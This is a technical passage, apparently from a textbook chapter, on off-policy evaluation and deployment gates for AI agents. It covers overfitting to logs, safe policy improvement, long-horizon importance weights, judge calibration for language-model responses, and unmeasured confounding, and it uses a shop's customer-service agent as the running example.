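None of these corrections is enough if the team judges the candidate on the same records it used to build it. In an extreme case, a candidate memorises the shop's log of 1,000 disputes, each with a different context. It repeats the old agent's action if that action ended well and takes the other action if it didn't. On any new dispute it behaves like the old agent, so its true value is 0.56.

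On the log, every failure gets a weight of zero. The 80 successes that the old agent resolved alone get a weight of 5, and the 480 that it handed over get 1.25. The estimate is (80 × 5 + 480 × 1.25)/1,000 = 1.00, a perfect score, and the textbook 95% lower bound is 0.93. The propensities are correct and support holds, but this is far too high because the candidate depends on the same outcomes used to compute the bound.

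A union bound would have to cover all 2 to the power of 1,000 rules that the training could have produced from those disputes. Hoeffding's margin would then be about 3, which is too large to be useful. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the usual procedure of choosing a policy by its importance-weighted estimate and then evaluating it on a separate dataset. The reward model must also be fitted on data separate from the evaluation dataset, but Jiang and Li point out that it may share the candidate's training data.

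A developer who rewrites the agent's prompt until it handles failed conversations from the log also breaks this rule, because doing so fits the candidate to the log even if no model is trained. The shop therefore needs to set aside the test records before anyone starts work on the new agent.

### Keeping the old agent when nothing passes

Safe policy improvement is the name for methods that return a new policy only if there is enough evidence that it is at least as good as the baseline, and otherwise keep the baseline. Jiang and Li tested such a rule on the mountain-car task. The old policy chose its actions at random. They used between 20% and 80% of the log to train a new policy, then mixed it with the old one in ten different proportions, which gave 40 candidates. They scored each on the remaining data by

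score = estimate − k × standard error,

and chose the highest score, or kept the old policy if no score beat its value. A larger k means more pessimism.

The trained policies were mostly good, and the best results came from k = 0, which means no pessimism. Jiang and Li then reversed the training so that it produced policies worse than the old one. With these candidates, the rule became less safe as k fell. Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on the quality of the candidates, which the team doesn't know in advance. Jiang and Li also found that doubly robust estimates led to much larger improvements than plain importance weighting, which was rarely precise enough for the rule to approve a policy that differed much from the old one. With 5,000 episodes, the doubly robust version was at least as safe for the same k. But k controls the error rate for a single candidate, and the rule took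 the best of 40 without correcting for the number of candidates.

A gate accepts or rejects a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that instead decides separately for each action in each situation. SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for any action that appears in the log fewer than N times in that situation, and can change the other probabilities to improve the policy.

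Suppose that for disputed delivery fees, the old agent hands over 60% of cases, resolves 35% alone and asks for a receipt in 5%. If N is 50 and the log contains only 30 requests for a receipt, SPIBB keeps that action at 5% and assigns the other 95% to whichever of the two common actions has the better estimated result.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

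( 4G / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2SK · 2^S / δ ) ) − estimated improvement.

Here G is the largest possible total reward, S the number of situations, K the number of actions, and γ a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. One of the SPIBB experiments used a five-by-five grid in which the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, far larger than either score. The formula therefore guarantees nothing at the thresholds used in the experiments, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from the experimental results.

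That evidence is fairly strong for small problems. The tests used 100,000 generated logs for each setting and measured the average score in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the log improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large logs. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained them only once or twice, and a lucky result made them look excellent. SPIBB stayed above the baseline in nearly every setting, falling slightly below it only when N was low and the log had just ten episodes. A variant that can take the rare actions less often than the baseline, but not more often, did better still in most tests, though it has no proof of safety.

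On randomly generated problems with 50 situations, the value of this caution depended on how good the baseline was. Only the SPIBB methods were safe when the baseline was very good. With a poor baseline, almost any change was an improvement, and SPIBB was too conservative until the logs became large. SPIBB also requires counting how often each situation occurs. Customer conversations rarely repeat, so the shop would have to decide which are similar enough to count together.

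### The case against pessimism

Ranking by lower bounds favours candidates that act like the old agent, because their weights are close to 1 and their margins are small. This helps avoid choosing B when it is the worse candidate, but it also makes B less likely to be chosen when it is better. If A is worth 0.80 and B is worth 0.90, with the same margins as before, ranking by lower bounds picks B in only about 14% of logs, while choosing the highest estimate picks it in 68%.

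The loss can also last, because if the shop deploys A, its new logs will again contain few of the actions that B would take, and B's bound will stay low. The shop can avoid this by taking the gate's third option, collecting more data. A candidate with a high estimate and a low bound is a good choice for a small trial. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly advises teams whose logs have poor coverage to delay deployment until they have more data.

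Another difficulty is that "the worst case" can mean different things. Suppose the log is too small to show whether people settle 90% or 50% of a certain kind of dispute. The old agent hands all of these disputes to people. Candidate C would resolve them all alone, with a known success rate of 60%. Candidate D would still hand them over but add better notes, which would raise people's success rate by three percentage points, whether it is currently 90% or 50%.

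| | If people settle 90% | If people settle 50% | Worst value | Worst gain over the old agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Candidate C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Candidate D | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.53 | +0.03 |

A shop that wants the highest worst-case value would choose C, which may be 30 points worse than the old agent. If it wants the best worst-case gain over the old agent, it would choose D, which is better than the old agent in both cases. D also has the smaller worst-case regret, which is the most a choice could fall short of the best available agent: 7 points, compared with 33 for C.

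Laroche and colleagues found that the first criterion, maximising worst-case value, can fail badly. In the grid test, a method that used it learned to stay in the middle, where the log had the most data, and ignored the goal. Searching all possible policies for the best worst-case improvement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in general. But if the list of candidates is short, the shop can compute a lower bound on each one's improvement and rank the candidates by those bounds.

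Some people argue for pessimism because it is optimal in the worst case. Jin and colleagues proved that, when the best policy's actions have propensities of at least p*, no method can guarantee an average shortfall below 0.12 · √( d / (p* · n) ). Their pessimistic method matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors. But if every action has a propensity of at least p*, choosing the highest estimate achieves essentially the same rate. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism when coverage is even. When coverage is uneven, no method has a better worst-case rate than pessimism, but another method could match that rate and do better on typical problems.

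### Training with a bound and certifying with one

Besides using lower bounds to choose among finished candidates, a team can train a policy to maximize its lower bound. Jin and colleagues do this for decision trees, but the margin makes an already difficult search harder, so they have to approximate it.

The search becomes a serious problem when there are many possible actions. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, trained recommendation policies on three datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and one million items. They compared importance-weighted estimates of value, including versions that shrink large weights, with a simpler objective:

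U(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ · ln π(Aᵢ | xᵢ)

Training on U makes the policy imitate the logged actions, with a larger weight gᵢ on those that earned higher rewards. In one version, gᵢ is the reward divided by the propensity, with very small propensities raised to a minimum value. For a common simple type of policy, U has no suboptimal local maxima where training can get stuck. With the importance-weighted objectives, the number of these maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

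The simpler objective produced better policies on all three datasets, and its results changed little with the training settings. The main comparison was with estimates of value, not lower bounds, so it is only indirect evidence against pessimistic training. A lower bound built from those estimates would add a penalty but still contain the same difficult objective. However, Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, also reports strong results for training objectives that combine smoothed weights with pessimism. It is not yet known which kind of objective generally trains better policies.

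The deployment gate doesn't depend on that answer. U is useless as an estimate of value, and Aouali and Sakhi warn against using it to evaluate policies, or to choose among them when the choice depends on accurate values. Its errors were too large to fit on the same chart as the other methods' errors. The shop could still train a candidate with U and then compute an ordinary lower bound for it on held-out records, and that bound would be as valid as any other candidate's. A candidate trained to have a high lower bound also needs a new bound from separate records, because the training will have exploited chance errors in the old one.

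Pessimistic training has the practical advantage of keeping the importance weights small, so the new bound computed at the deployment gate is likely to be close to the estimate.

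## Long episodes and generated text

Most of the examples so far involve one decision per case. An agent that handles a long conversation or edits a program makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. This series is called an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H.

### How the weights multiply

The probability of an episode combines the agent's probability of each action with the environment's probability of each response, such as what the customer writes next. The environment's part is the same for both agents, so it cancels when we divide the candidate's probability by the old agent's. The weight of an episode is therefore the product of the weights of its decisions:

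W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_H

The shop can compute this without a model of its customers, but the variance can be very large. Suppose a business customer disputes ten charges in one conversation and the agent decides each in turn. The old agent resolves each dispute alone with probability 0.2, and the candidate would do so with probability 0.8. As before, the mean squared weight of one decision is 3.25. For ten decisions it is 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000. The shop would therefore need roughly 131,000 logged episodes to match the precision of one run of the candidate. The table also shows the result if the old agent had resolved half the disputes alone.

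| Horizon | Mean squared weight, old agent at 20% | Mean squared weight, old agent at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 363 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 131,000 | 22 |
| 20 | 17 billion | 469 |

In a typical logged episode of ten disputes, the old agent resolves two alone and hands over eight, which gives a weight of 1/4,096. The candidate would resolve at least seven alone in 88% of its episodes, but the old agent does so in fewer than one in 1,000. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 42% chance of containing no such episodes.

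Over long horizons, the method therefore works only for candidates very similar to the old agent. To keep the mean squared weight at 3.25 over 100 decisions, the candidate could resolve at most about 24% of disputes alone, compared with the old agent's 20%.

### Per-decision weights and state-based methods

In 2000 Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh published a version that gives each reward only the weights of the decisions before it:

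V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ ( wᵢ₁ · wᵢ₂ · … · wᵢₜ ) · Rᵢₜ

This works because the reward for the third dispute can't depend on what the agent does about the seventh. The old agent must still have had some chance of producing every sequence of actions that leads the candidate to a reward. If the shop scores each dispute separately, the mean squared weight is 3.25 for the first reward and reaches 131,000 only for the last. But per-decision weights don't help if the only reward comes at the end, such as whether the customer stays or a program passes its tests.

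State-based methods avoid the product. They assume that a short description of the situation, the state, contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. The weight of a decision at step t is then

[ dₜ(s) / d⁰ₜ(s) ] · [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ],

where dₜ(s) is how often the candidate would be in state s at that step and d⁰ₜ(s) is how often the old agent was. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether the customer is calm or annoyed. If the candidate would face annoyed customers 40% of the time at the tenth dispute and the old agent faced them 20% of the time, the first factor is 2. With an action weight of 4, the total is 8, whereas the product of ten action weights can exceed a million.

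The shop has to estimate the candidate's state frequencies from the log. Another state-based method, fitted Q evaluation, avoids this by working backwards from the last decision. At each step it fits a model that predicts the remaining reward for each state and action.

Both approaches need the log to cover the states and actions the candidate would reach, but not its entire sequences. They also need the right definition of a state, and fitted Q evaluation needs a model that can represent future rewards. For a conversation, the safest state is the full transcript. But only one sequence of actions leads to any given transcript, so the ratio of state frequencies becomes the product of weights again. A shorter summary avoids this only if it leaves out nothing that matters.

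### When the old agent remembers

When the old agent's choices depend on earlier events, a log may not be good enough, even if the agent tried every action and visited every state often. Jajoo (2026) proved this in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*.

In the example used for the proof, an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane or pass through one of two gates. The upper gate always leads to the upper lane, and the lower gate to the lower lane. The reward comes only at the end. It is 1 with probability 1/4 in the upper lane and 3/4 in the lower lane, and otherwise 0. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The candidate always continues, so it stays in that lane, and its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

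The old agent chooses each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. After that, its choice depends on the last gate it used.

| Last gate used | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Upper | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Lower | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Every action always has a probability of at least 1/6, and from the second step on, the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. The old agent's later actions also give a clue to its current lane, because it tends to repeat its last gate. Yuheng Zhang and Nan Jiang showed in 2025 that conditions like these make evaluation practical if the old agent has no memory. They conjectured that the same conditions would not be enough for an agent with memory.

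Passing through any gate erases the effect of the first step, so from then on the log looks the same whichever lane the first step led to. Only episodes in which the old agent continued every time are informative, and their share is (1/3) · (2/3)^(H−2).

| Horizon | Informative episodes | Episodes needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,400 | 143,982 |

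An estimate succeeds if it is within 1/8 of the true value. The numbers in the table apply to the best possible estimator, even one that is given the old agent's probabilities and everything about the environment except that first step. In all three rows, the log would contain about 6.4 informative episodes on average. Seven episodes from the candidate itself would be enough at any horizon. The proof checker Lean verified the main results. In simulations at the required sample sizes, failure rates were between 8.6% and 10.2%.

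Adding the old agent's memory to the state doesn't help, because it creates a new state, "no gate used yet". The candidate never leaves this state, but the old agent had almost always left it by the late steps of a long episode.

This matters for language-model agents because they usually read the history of an episode before choosing each action. Suppose an old coding agent often restores the original files, undoing its first edit. A candidate that never restores them must work with that edit until the episode ends. The log may contain every action and every common state of the files, but almost no episodes in which the first edit stays in place to the end. Before relying on a state-based estimate, the team should check how many logged episodes follow the path the candidate would take.

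The two-lane example is a worst case, in which a single fact determines the candidate's value and the old agent almost always erases the evidence. Real tasks often provide more clues, and logs can be enough if the distant past stops mattering. Typical logs may still be useful, even though the theorem shows that frequent visits to every state and action do not guarantee a good estimate.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, reached the same conclusion with a different construction, in which the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to 4^(H−1). They also found a remedy, which is to measure the hidden fact before the old agent erases it. If the measuring instrument has a known accuracy, measuring a fixed share of episodes stops the requirement from growing with the horizon. If the instrument has an unknown bias, early measurements alone aren't enough. The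 evaluator also needs measurements taken after a reset, when the true distribution is known, to estimate the bias. With early measurements in a share u of episodes and calibration measurements in a share v, the number of episodes needed is proportional to

1 / ( ε² · [ 4^(−(H−1)) + uv/(u + v) ] ),

where ε is the permitted error. At a horizon of 10, the term in square brackets is about 0.000004 without measurements and 0.05 with u = v = 0.1. A coding agent's software could apply the same idea by running the tests and saving the results before the agent restores any files. Running those tests on programs with known faults would show how reliable they are.

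### When one action is a whole response

For a language model that talks to customers, one action is an entire response, and the response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A single response therefore has the same problem as a long episode. Even if the mean squared weight is only 1.02 per token, it is about 20,000 for a response of 500 tokens.

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, studied whether people's ratings of one model's responses could be used to evaluate another. They proposed taking the most frequent responses to each query and rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to one over that list. Weighting is practical with the seven possible responses in their synthetic tests, but open-ended conversation rarely has so few.

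*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested what happens without one. The study collected responses from five policies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a changed prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful assistant. A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged every response. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores, so the results measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. The study compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, varying the number of prompts and the share with reference scores.

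| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised importance weighting | 38% |
| Importance weighting with stabilised weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust with stabilised weights | 94.1% |
| Scoring fresh responses from each policy | 94.4% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The doubly robust estimator also used fresh responses, and adding the weighted log to them brought no improvement.

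To compute the weights, Landesberg and Narayan used teacher forcing, which feeds a recorded response back into a model to find the probability the model gives it. The clone's weights should all have been exactly 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but it was 26%. They suspect the shortfall came from differences in how the software splits text into tokens, randomness in the provider's service and rounding errors. The other three policies had effective sample sizes below 1%. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models, so a shop using those models could not have calculated the weights.

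Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size to more than 80% for every policy. The method fits curves that predict a response's weight from its judge score, then blends them with a constant weight of 1 to reduce the variance. This makes the weights much more even, but they contain less information about the candidate. With an effective sample size of 95%, the standard deviation of the weights is only about 0.22. If every weight were 1, each candidate's estimate would equal the logging policy's average, and ranking the candidates would be impossible.

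The average error does not reflect this problem. The stabilised estimates had a typical error of about 0.025, as low as the error from scoring fresh responses. But this figure excludes the unhelpful assistant, and the other policies' values were probably close to the logging policy's average.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error. Let T be a set of prompts and responses typical of the candidate. The candidate produces a response in T with probability α, and the logging policy with probability β. Let σ² be the smallest variance of the reward for any fixed prompt and response in T. For n records,

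(1) n · SE² = Var(wR)

(2) ≥ E[ w² · Var(R | x, a) ]

(3) ≥ σ² · E[ w² · 1{(x, a) in T} ]

(4) = σ² · (α²/β) · (1 + χ²)

Line 2 keeps only the variance that remains once the prompt and response are fixed. Line 3 ignores everything outside T and uses the smallest reward variance inside it. For line 4, the logged weights inside T average α/β, and χ² is their variance divided by the square of that average. Their mean square is therefore (α/β)² · (1 + χ²), and multiplying by T's share of the log, β, gives line 4. Taking square roots,

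SE ≥ ( σα / √(βn) ) · √(1 + χ²)

In the example with ten disputes, let T be the set of episodes in which the agent resolves at least seven alone. Then α is 0.88 and β is 0.00086, so α/√β is about 30. The weights also vary within T, which multiplies this ratio by another 12. If each episode ends in success or failure, with a success rate between 40% and 60%, the standard error from 1,000 episodes is at least 5.6, although the value being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

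The proof applies only to the true weights, so it doesn't fully support the claim that no stabilisation can overcome this limit. Stabilised or clipped weights can have a much smaller standard error if the evaluator accepts bias, and bias is probably why the stabilised estimates ranked the policies so badly. The bound is also zero if the same response always receives the same reward, even though the weights can still cause large variance through the part dropped in line 2.

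### The 0.70 threshold

To measure coverage, Landesberg and Narayan calculate how unlikely each response is under the candidate, using the average negative log-probability per token. They set a cut-off that 90% of the candidate's own responses fall below, so α is 0.9. Coverage is the share of logged responses below the same cut-off, which estimates β. They recommend against relying on importance weighting when coverage is under 0.70.

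The table compares the error factor they reported for each policy with the part that comes from coverage alone, 0.9/√β.

| Policy | Coverage | Reported error factor | Part from coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Changed prompt | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Unhelpful assistant | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

Most of the error factor comes from the uneven weights inside T. The changed prompt had the best coverage of the three policies that differed from the logging policy, but also the largest error factor. The clone's coverage should have been 90%, so the unreliable probabilities appear to have affected this measure too.

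The threshold does not follow from the bound. At a coverage of 0.70, the coverage part is only 1.08, and nothing special happens there. Landesberg and Narayan describe the threshold as "operationally calibrated" for about 5,000 records and a difference of 0.02 between policies, but they do not derive it. In their benchmark it separated the clone from the other three policies, as would any threshold between 50% and 79%. A shop could use 0.70 as a warning sign, but passing it would not show that the estimate is reliable.

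The experiment with real models cannot separate the effects of poor coverage from those of wrong probabilities. A simulation with exact weights shows that poor coverage alone can cause failure. For medium and large differences between policies, coverage fell from over 80% with 25 tokens to under 1% with 400, and the error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error of estimates from fresh responses stayed near 0.01. The simulated tokens were independent, unlike those in real text, but the weights multiply in the same way.

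### Calibrating and auditing a judge

Scoring fresh responses requires no importance weights, but it requires a trustworthy judge. Landesberg and Narayan's judge could be biased, for example towards longer answers, so they calibrated it using GPT-5 scores for a small share of the logging policy's responses. They recommend combining the judge's score and the response's length into an index, then fitting a curve that converts the index into an expected GPT-5 score. The curve never falls as the index rises, and its average matches the average GPT-5 score in the calibration sample.

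The final estimate adds a correction for the remaining errors:

V̂ = average of f(S) over all responses + average of ( Y − f₋(S) ) over the responses with reference scores

Here S is the judge's score, Y is the GPT-5 score, f is the calibration curve and f₋ is a curve fitted without the response in question. The method computes confidence intervals by resampling the prompts and refitting the curve each time. In tests, 95% intervals based on uncalibrated judge scores never contained the true value, while the resampled intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 scores for 5% of them, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5.

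A curve fitted to one policy's responses may be wrong for another's. The transport audit checks for this by collecting reference scores for about 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses and testing whether the average error is zero. The clone, the changed prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful assistant failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31. It still ranked last, but a deployment gate needs an accurate value as well as a ranking. When a policy fails the audit, Landesberg and Narayan advise recalibrating or refusing to report a value.

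In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini failed the audit when it judged its own programs, overrating them by 0.065.

An audit this small can easily miss a bias large enough to reverse the deployment decision. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. The candidate that resolves every routine request alone and hands over every dispute was only 0.025 better than the old agent.

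*OTROPE* uses old human ratings to correct the judge's scores for new responses. It converts each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning, then weights the old responses so that together they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. In the basic version, an old response's weight is the share of new responses for which it is the nearest match. The correction is the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old responses. This method doesn't need token probabilities, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar vectors. Two replies that differ only in offering a £10 or a £100 refund might have nearly identical vectors but very different consequences.

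### Weighting a few discrete choices

Importance weighting remains useful when the candidate changes only a few recorded choices, such as which tool to call. Suppose the agent first chooses a tool and a style, and a text generator g then writes the response:

π(tool, style, text | x) = π(tool, style | x) · g(text | x, tool, style)

If both agents use the same generator, g cancels from the importance weight, however long the response is. The shop could use this to evaluate a new rule for handing cases over, but not a new language model or a new prompt that changes how the agent writes, because those would change g.

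Long episodes remain a problem even when the agent has few actions to choose from. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) restricted a language model to 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses, chosen every four hours. This let them compute the candidate's probabilities exactly, though they had to estimate the clinicians'. The weight of a whole hospital stay is still a product of the ratios at each decision, and they warn that such weights can become concentrated on a few stays. Their doubly robust estimate was 0.214 higher for the candidate than for the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The more concentrated the weights are, the more that result depends on the fitted model of future rewards.

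In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) avoided multiplying weights across turns by treating each turn as a separate decision. Seven students rated 280 responses from a health coach that could search the web, run code or send emails, and could answer concisely or in detail. The researchers weighted only the choices of tool and style, and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They do not claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation, since a tool call in one turn can affect later turns.

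They compared four rules for using tools, including these two:

| Rule | Tool results and engagement | User satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |

Always using a tool had the highest weighted total of the four, but it scored lower than never using one on each measure alone. The total gives more weight to tool results for users with high health literacy and to satisfaction for those with low health literacy. The apparent improvement therefore depends on how the researchers weighted the rewards.

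The average also hid harm to one group. For users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered the first measure by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations, compared with never using one. Users with high literacy and low confidence gained on both measures. A gate could protect such groups by requiring a separate lower bound for each, with a stricter error rate to account for the number of groups. But with seven users in four groups, at least one group had only one member, so these differences may reflect individuals rather than types of user.

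The coach's software had not recorded the propensities either, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from features of each turn and user. For the choice of tool, the estimates differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. The language model had chosen its tools after reading the conversation itself. If the features missed something in the text that led to both a tool call and a poor rating, the weights could not correct for it.

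## Unmeasured confounding: when the log omits what the old agent knew

A log can have plausible propensities, cover both actions evenly and hold any number of records, and still give a badly wrong estimate because the old agent had information about each case that the log omits.

### What the assumption requires

An unmeasured confounder is something that influenced both the logged action and its outcome but is missing from the log. The deployment gate's third premise is that there is none. Formally, for every action a,

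Y(a) is independent of A, given x.

Among cases with the same recorded context, the old agent's choice of action must not help predict how a case would have gone under either action.

A hidden factor biases the estimate only if it influences both the agent's action and the outcome. A customer's angry voice can do this if the agent hears it but the log keeps only a transcript. A random number generator that affects only the action causes no bias, nor does a customer's bad day that affects the outcome but that the agent can't detect.

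For episodes with several decisions, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* uses a version called sequential ignorability. It requires the action at each step, given the recorded history, to be independent of all later states and rewards that any sequence of actions would produce.

Confounding is easy to mistake for the other ways in which a log can mislead.

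| Problem | What the log lacks | Warning sign | Do more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing support | Outcomes of some of the candidate's actions | Average weight below 1 | No |
| Wrong propensities | The old agent's true probabilities in each recorded context | Often an average weight far from 1 | No |
| Small sample | Enough records | Wide interval | Yes |
| Unmeasured confounding | Something that influenced both action and outcome | None | No |

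### A harmful candidate that passes every check

Suppose half of the shop's cases are easy and half are hard. The old agent can tell which is which from the customer's account, but the software doesn't log the account or the difficulty. The old agent resolves 90% of easy cases alone and 10% of hard ones. Cases resolved alone always end well if they are easy and never if they are hard. People succeed in 60% of both kinds. A typical log of 1,000 cases then looks like this:

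| | Ended well when resolved alone | Ended well when handed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (not logged) | 450 of 450 | 30 of 50 |
| Hard (not logged) | 0 of 50 | 270 of 450 |
| What the log shows | 450 of 500 (90%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

A candidate would resolve every case alone. The old agent did so in half the logged cases, so the recorded propensity is 0.5 and the weights are 2 for cases resolved alone and 0 for the rest. The estimate is 2 × 450/1,000 = 0.90. In fact, the candidate would succeed in the easy half and fail in the hard half, so its value is 0.50, below the old agent's 0.75.

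None of the earlier checks gives a warning. Both actions are common, no weight exceeds 2, the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 500. A doubly robust estimate is also 0.90, because a reward model fitted to this log predicts 90% success for cases the agent resolves alone. The propensity of 0.5 is correct given what the log contains, but the old agent didn't use that probability in any single case.

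More data makes the decision worse. The table shows Hoeffding's 95% lower bound when the estimate is 0.90.

| Records | Lower bound | Gate's decision | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | Refuse | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | Deploy | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | Deploy | 0.50 |

With 100 records, the shop avoids the mistake only because the interval is wide. As the log grows, the interval narrows around the wrong number.

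A better estimator could not fix this. Suppose that in a second shop all cases are alike, the old agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to resolve each case alone or hand it over, and cases end well 90% of the time when resolved alone and 60% when handed over. The log would contain the same four totals as the first shop's, but the candidate's true value would be 0.90. A method that uses only the log must produce the same estimate for both shops, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

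Unmeasured confounding can make a value estimate too high or too low. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a walking robot that must choose between small and big steps. When the robot is unsteady, an unrecorded factor determines which step will steady it. The best policy that can't observe this factor is worth 5.0 from an unsteady start. Standard methods estimate 10 from the logs of a demonstrator who always chose the right step, and −23 from the logs of one who always chose the wrong step. Logs from a skilled old agent can therefore make the task look easier than it is for a new agent that knows less.

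Pessimism about rare actions does not help with confounding, because the misleading actions may be common. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, trained a simulated hopping robot that couldn't sense its thigh joint's angle. It reached less than half the performance of a robot with full sensing. They then tried to guide it with values learned from a fully sensing robot's logs using conservative Q-learning, which gives low values to poorly covered actions. This did not solve the problem, and they conclude that confounding is separate from coverage.

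### Why saving the true propensity is enough

The shop only needs to save the probability with which the old agent chose its action, computed with all the information the agent had at the time, and doesn't have to save the information itself.

Let U be everything the old agent used that the log omits, and let p = π₀(A | x, U) be its actual propensity. Suppose the software saves p and discards U. Then

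(1) E[ ( π(A | x) / p ) · R ]

(2) = E[ Σₐ π₀(a | x, U) · ( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x, U) ) · E( Y(a) | x, U, A = a ) ]

(3) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E( Y(a) | x, U, A = a ) ]

(4) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E( Y(a) | x, U ) ]

(5) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) · E( Y(a) | x ) ] = V(π)

Line 2 fixes x and U and averages over the actions the old agent might have taken. Line 3 cancels the old agent's probabilities, which must be nonzero for every action the candidate might take. Line 4 holds because, once x and U are fixed, only chance decided the action. Line 5 averages over U, which works because the candidate's probabilities don't depend on U.

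The hidden information enters the estimate only through p, the probability with which the old agent chose the logged action. Each logged decision is in effect a small randomised experiment with known probabilities, and the evaluator doesn't need to know why those probabilities differed from case to case.

In the example, the saved propensity for resolving a case alone is 0.9 if the case was easy and 0.1 if it was hard. The weights are therefore 1.11 and 10 instead of 2. The 450 easy successes contribute 450 × 1.11 ≈ 500, the 50 hard failures contribute nothing, and the estimate is 500/1,000 = 0.50, the true value. The doubly robust estimate is also 0.50, even though its reward model still predicts 90% success. The direct method uses only that model, so its estimate stays at 0.90. The more uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 500 to 180.

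This result is a reason to prefer logs from software to logs from people. A program that draws its actions at random can save the probability of each action it chose, but a doctor can't report having chosen a drug with probability 0.83. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that records the context, action and probability when it makes each decision, then adds the reward later.

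The protection disappears if someone re-estimates the propensities from the log. Counting actions gives 0.5 again, and the estimate returns to 0.90. Averaging the saved propensities over cases with the same recorded context has the same effect. Zhou and colleagues proved that using estimated propensities can give a more accurate estimate than using the true ones, but only when the log includes everything that influenced both the old agent's actions and the outcomes.

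Saved propensities also can't correct the estimate if the hidden information fully determined the action. Suppose the old agent resolved every easy case alone and handed over every hard one, so each saved propensity was 1. The estimate for a candidate that always hands cases over would be 0.30 instead of 0.60, because the log has no easy case that a person handled. The average weight would be 0.5 rather than 1, which would at least reveal the missing support. With propensities counted from the log, the average weight would be 1, and the candidate that resolves everything alone would get a perfect score.

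The candidate must also act only on recorded information. If it would read the same customer accounts as the old agent, its action probabilities would depend on them too, so the shop couldn't compute the numerator of the importance weight without those accounts.

### Where agent logs leave things out

An AI agent's log can omit influences on the agent's choices at several points. The table separates the omissions that researchers have documented from those inferred only by reasoning.

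| Hidden influence | Evidence | Would better logging repair it? | Would randomisation repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval or takeover | Documented | Yes, if the log keeps the agent's own choice and propensity | Yes, if people leave a random share of cases alone |
| System prompts and retrieved documents | Reasoned for agents; similar errors documented on websites | Yes | Yes |
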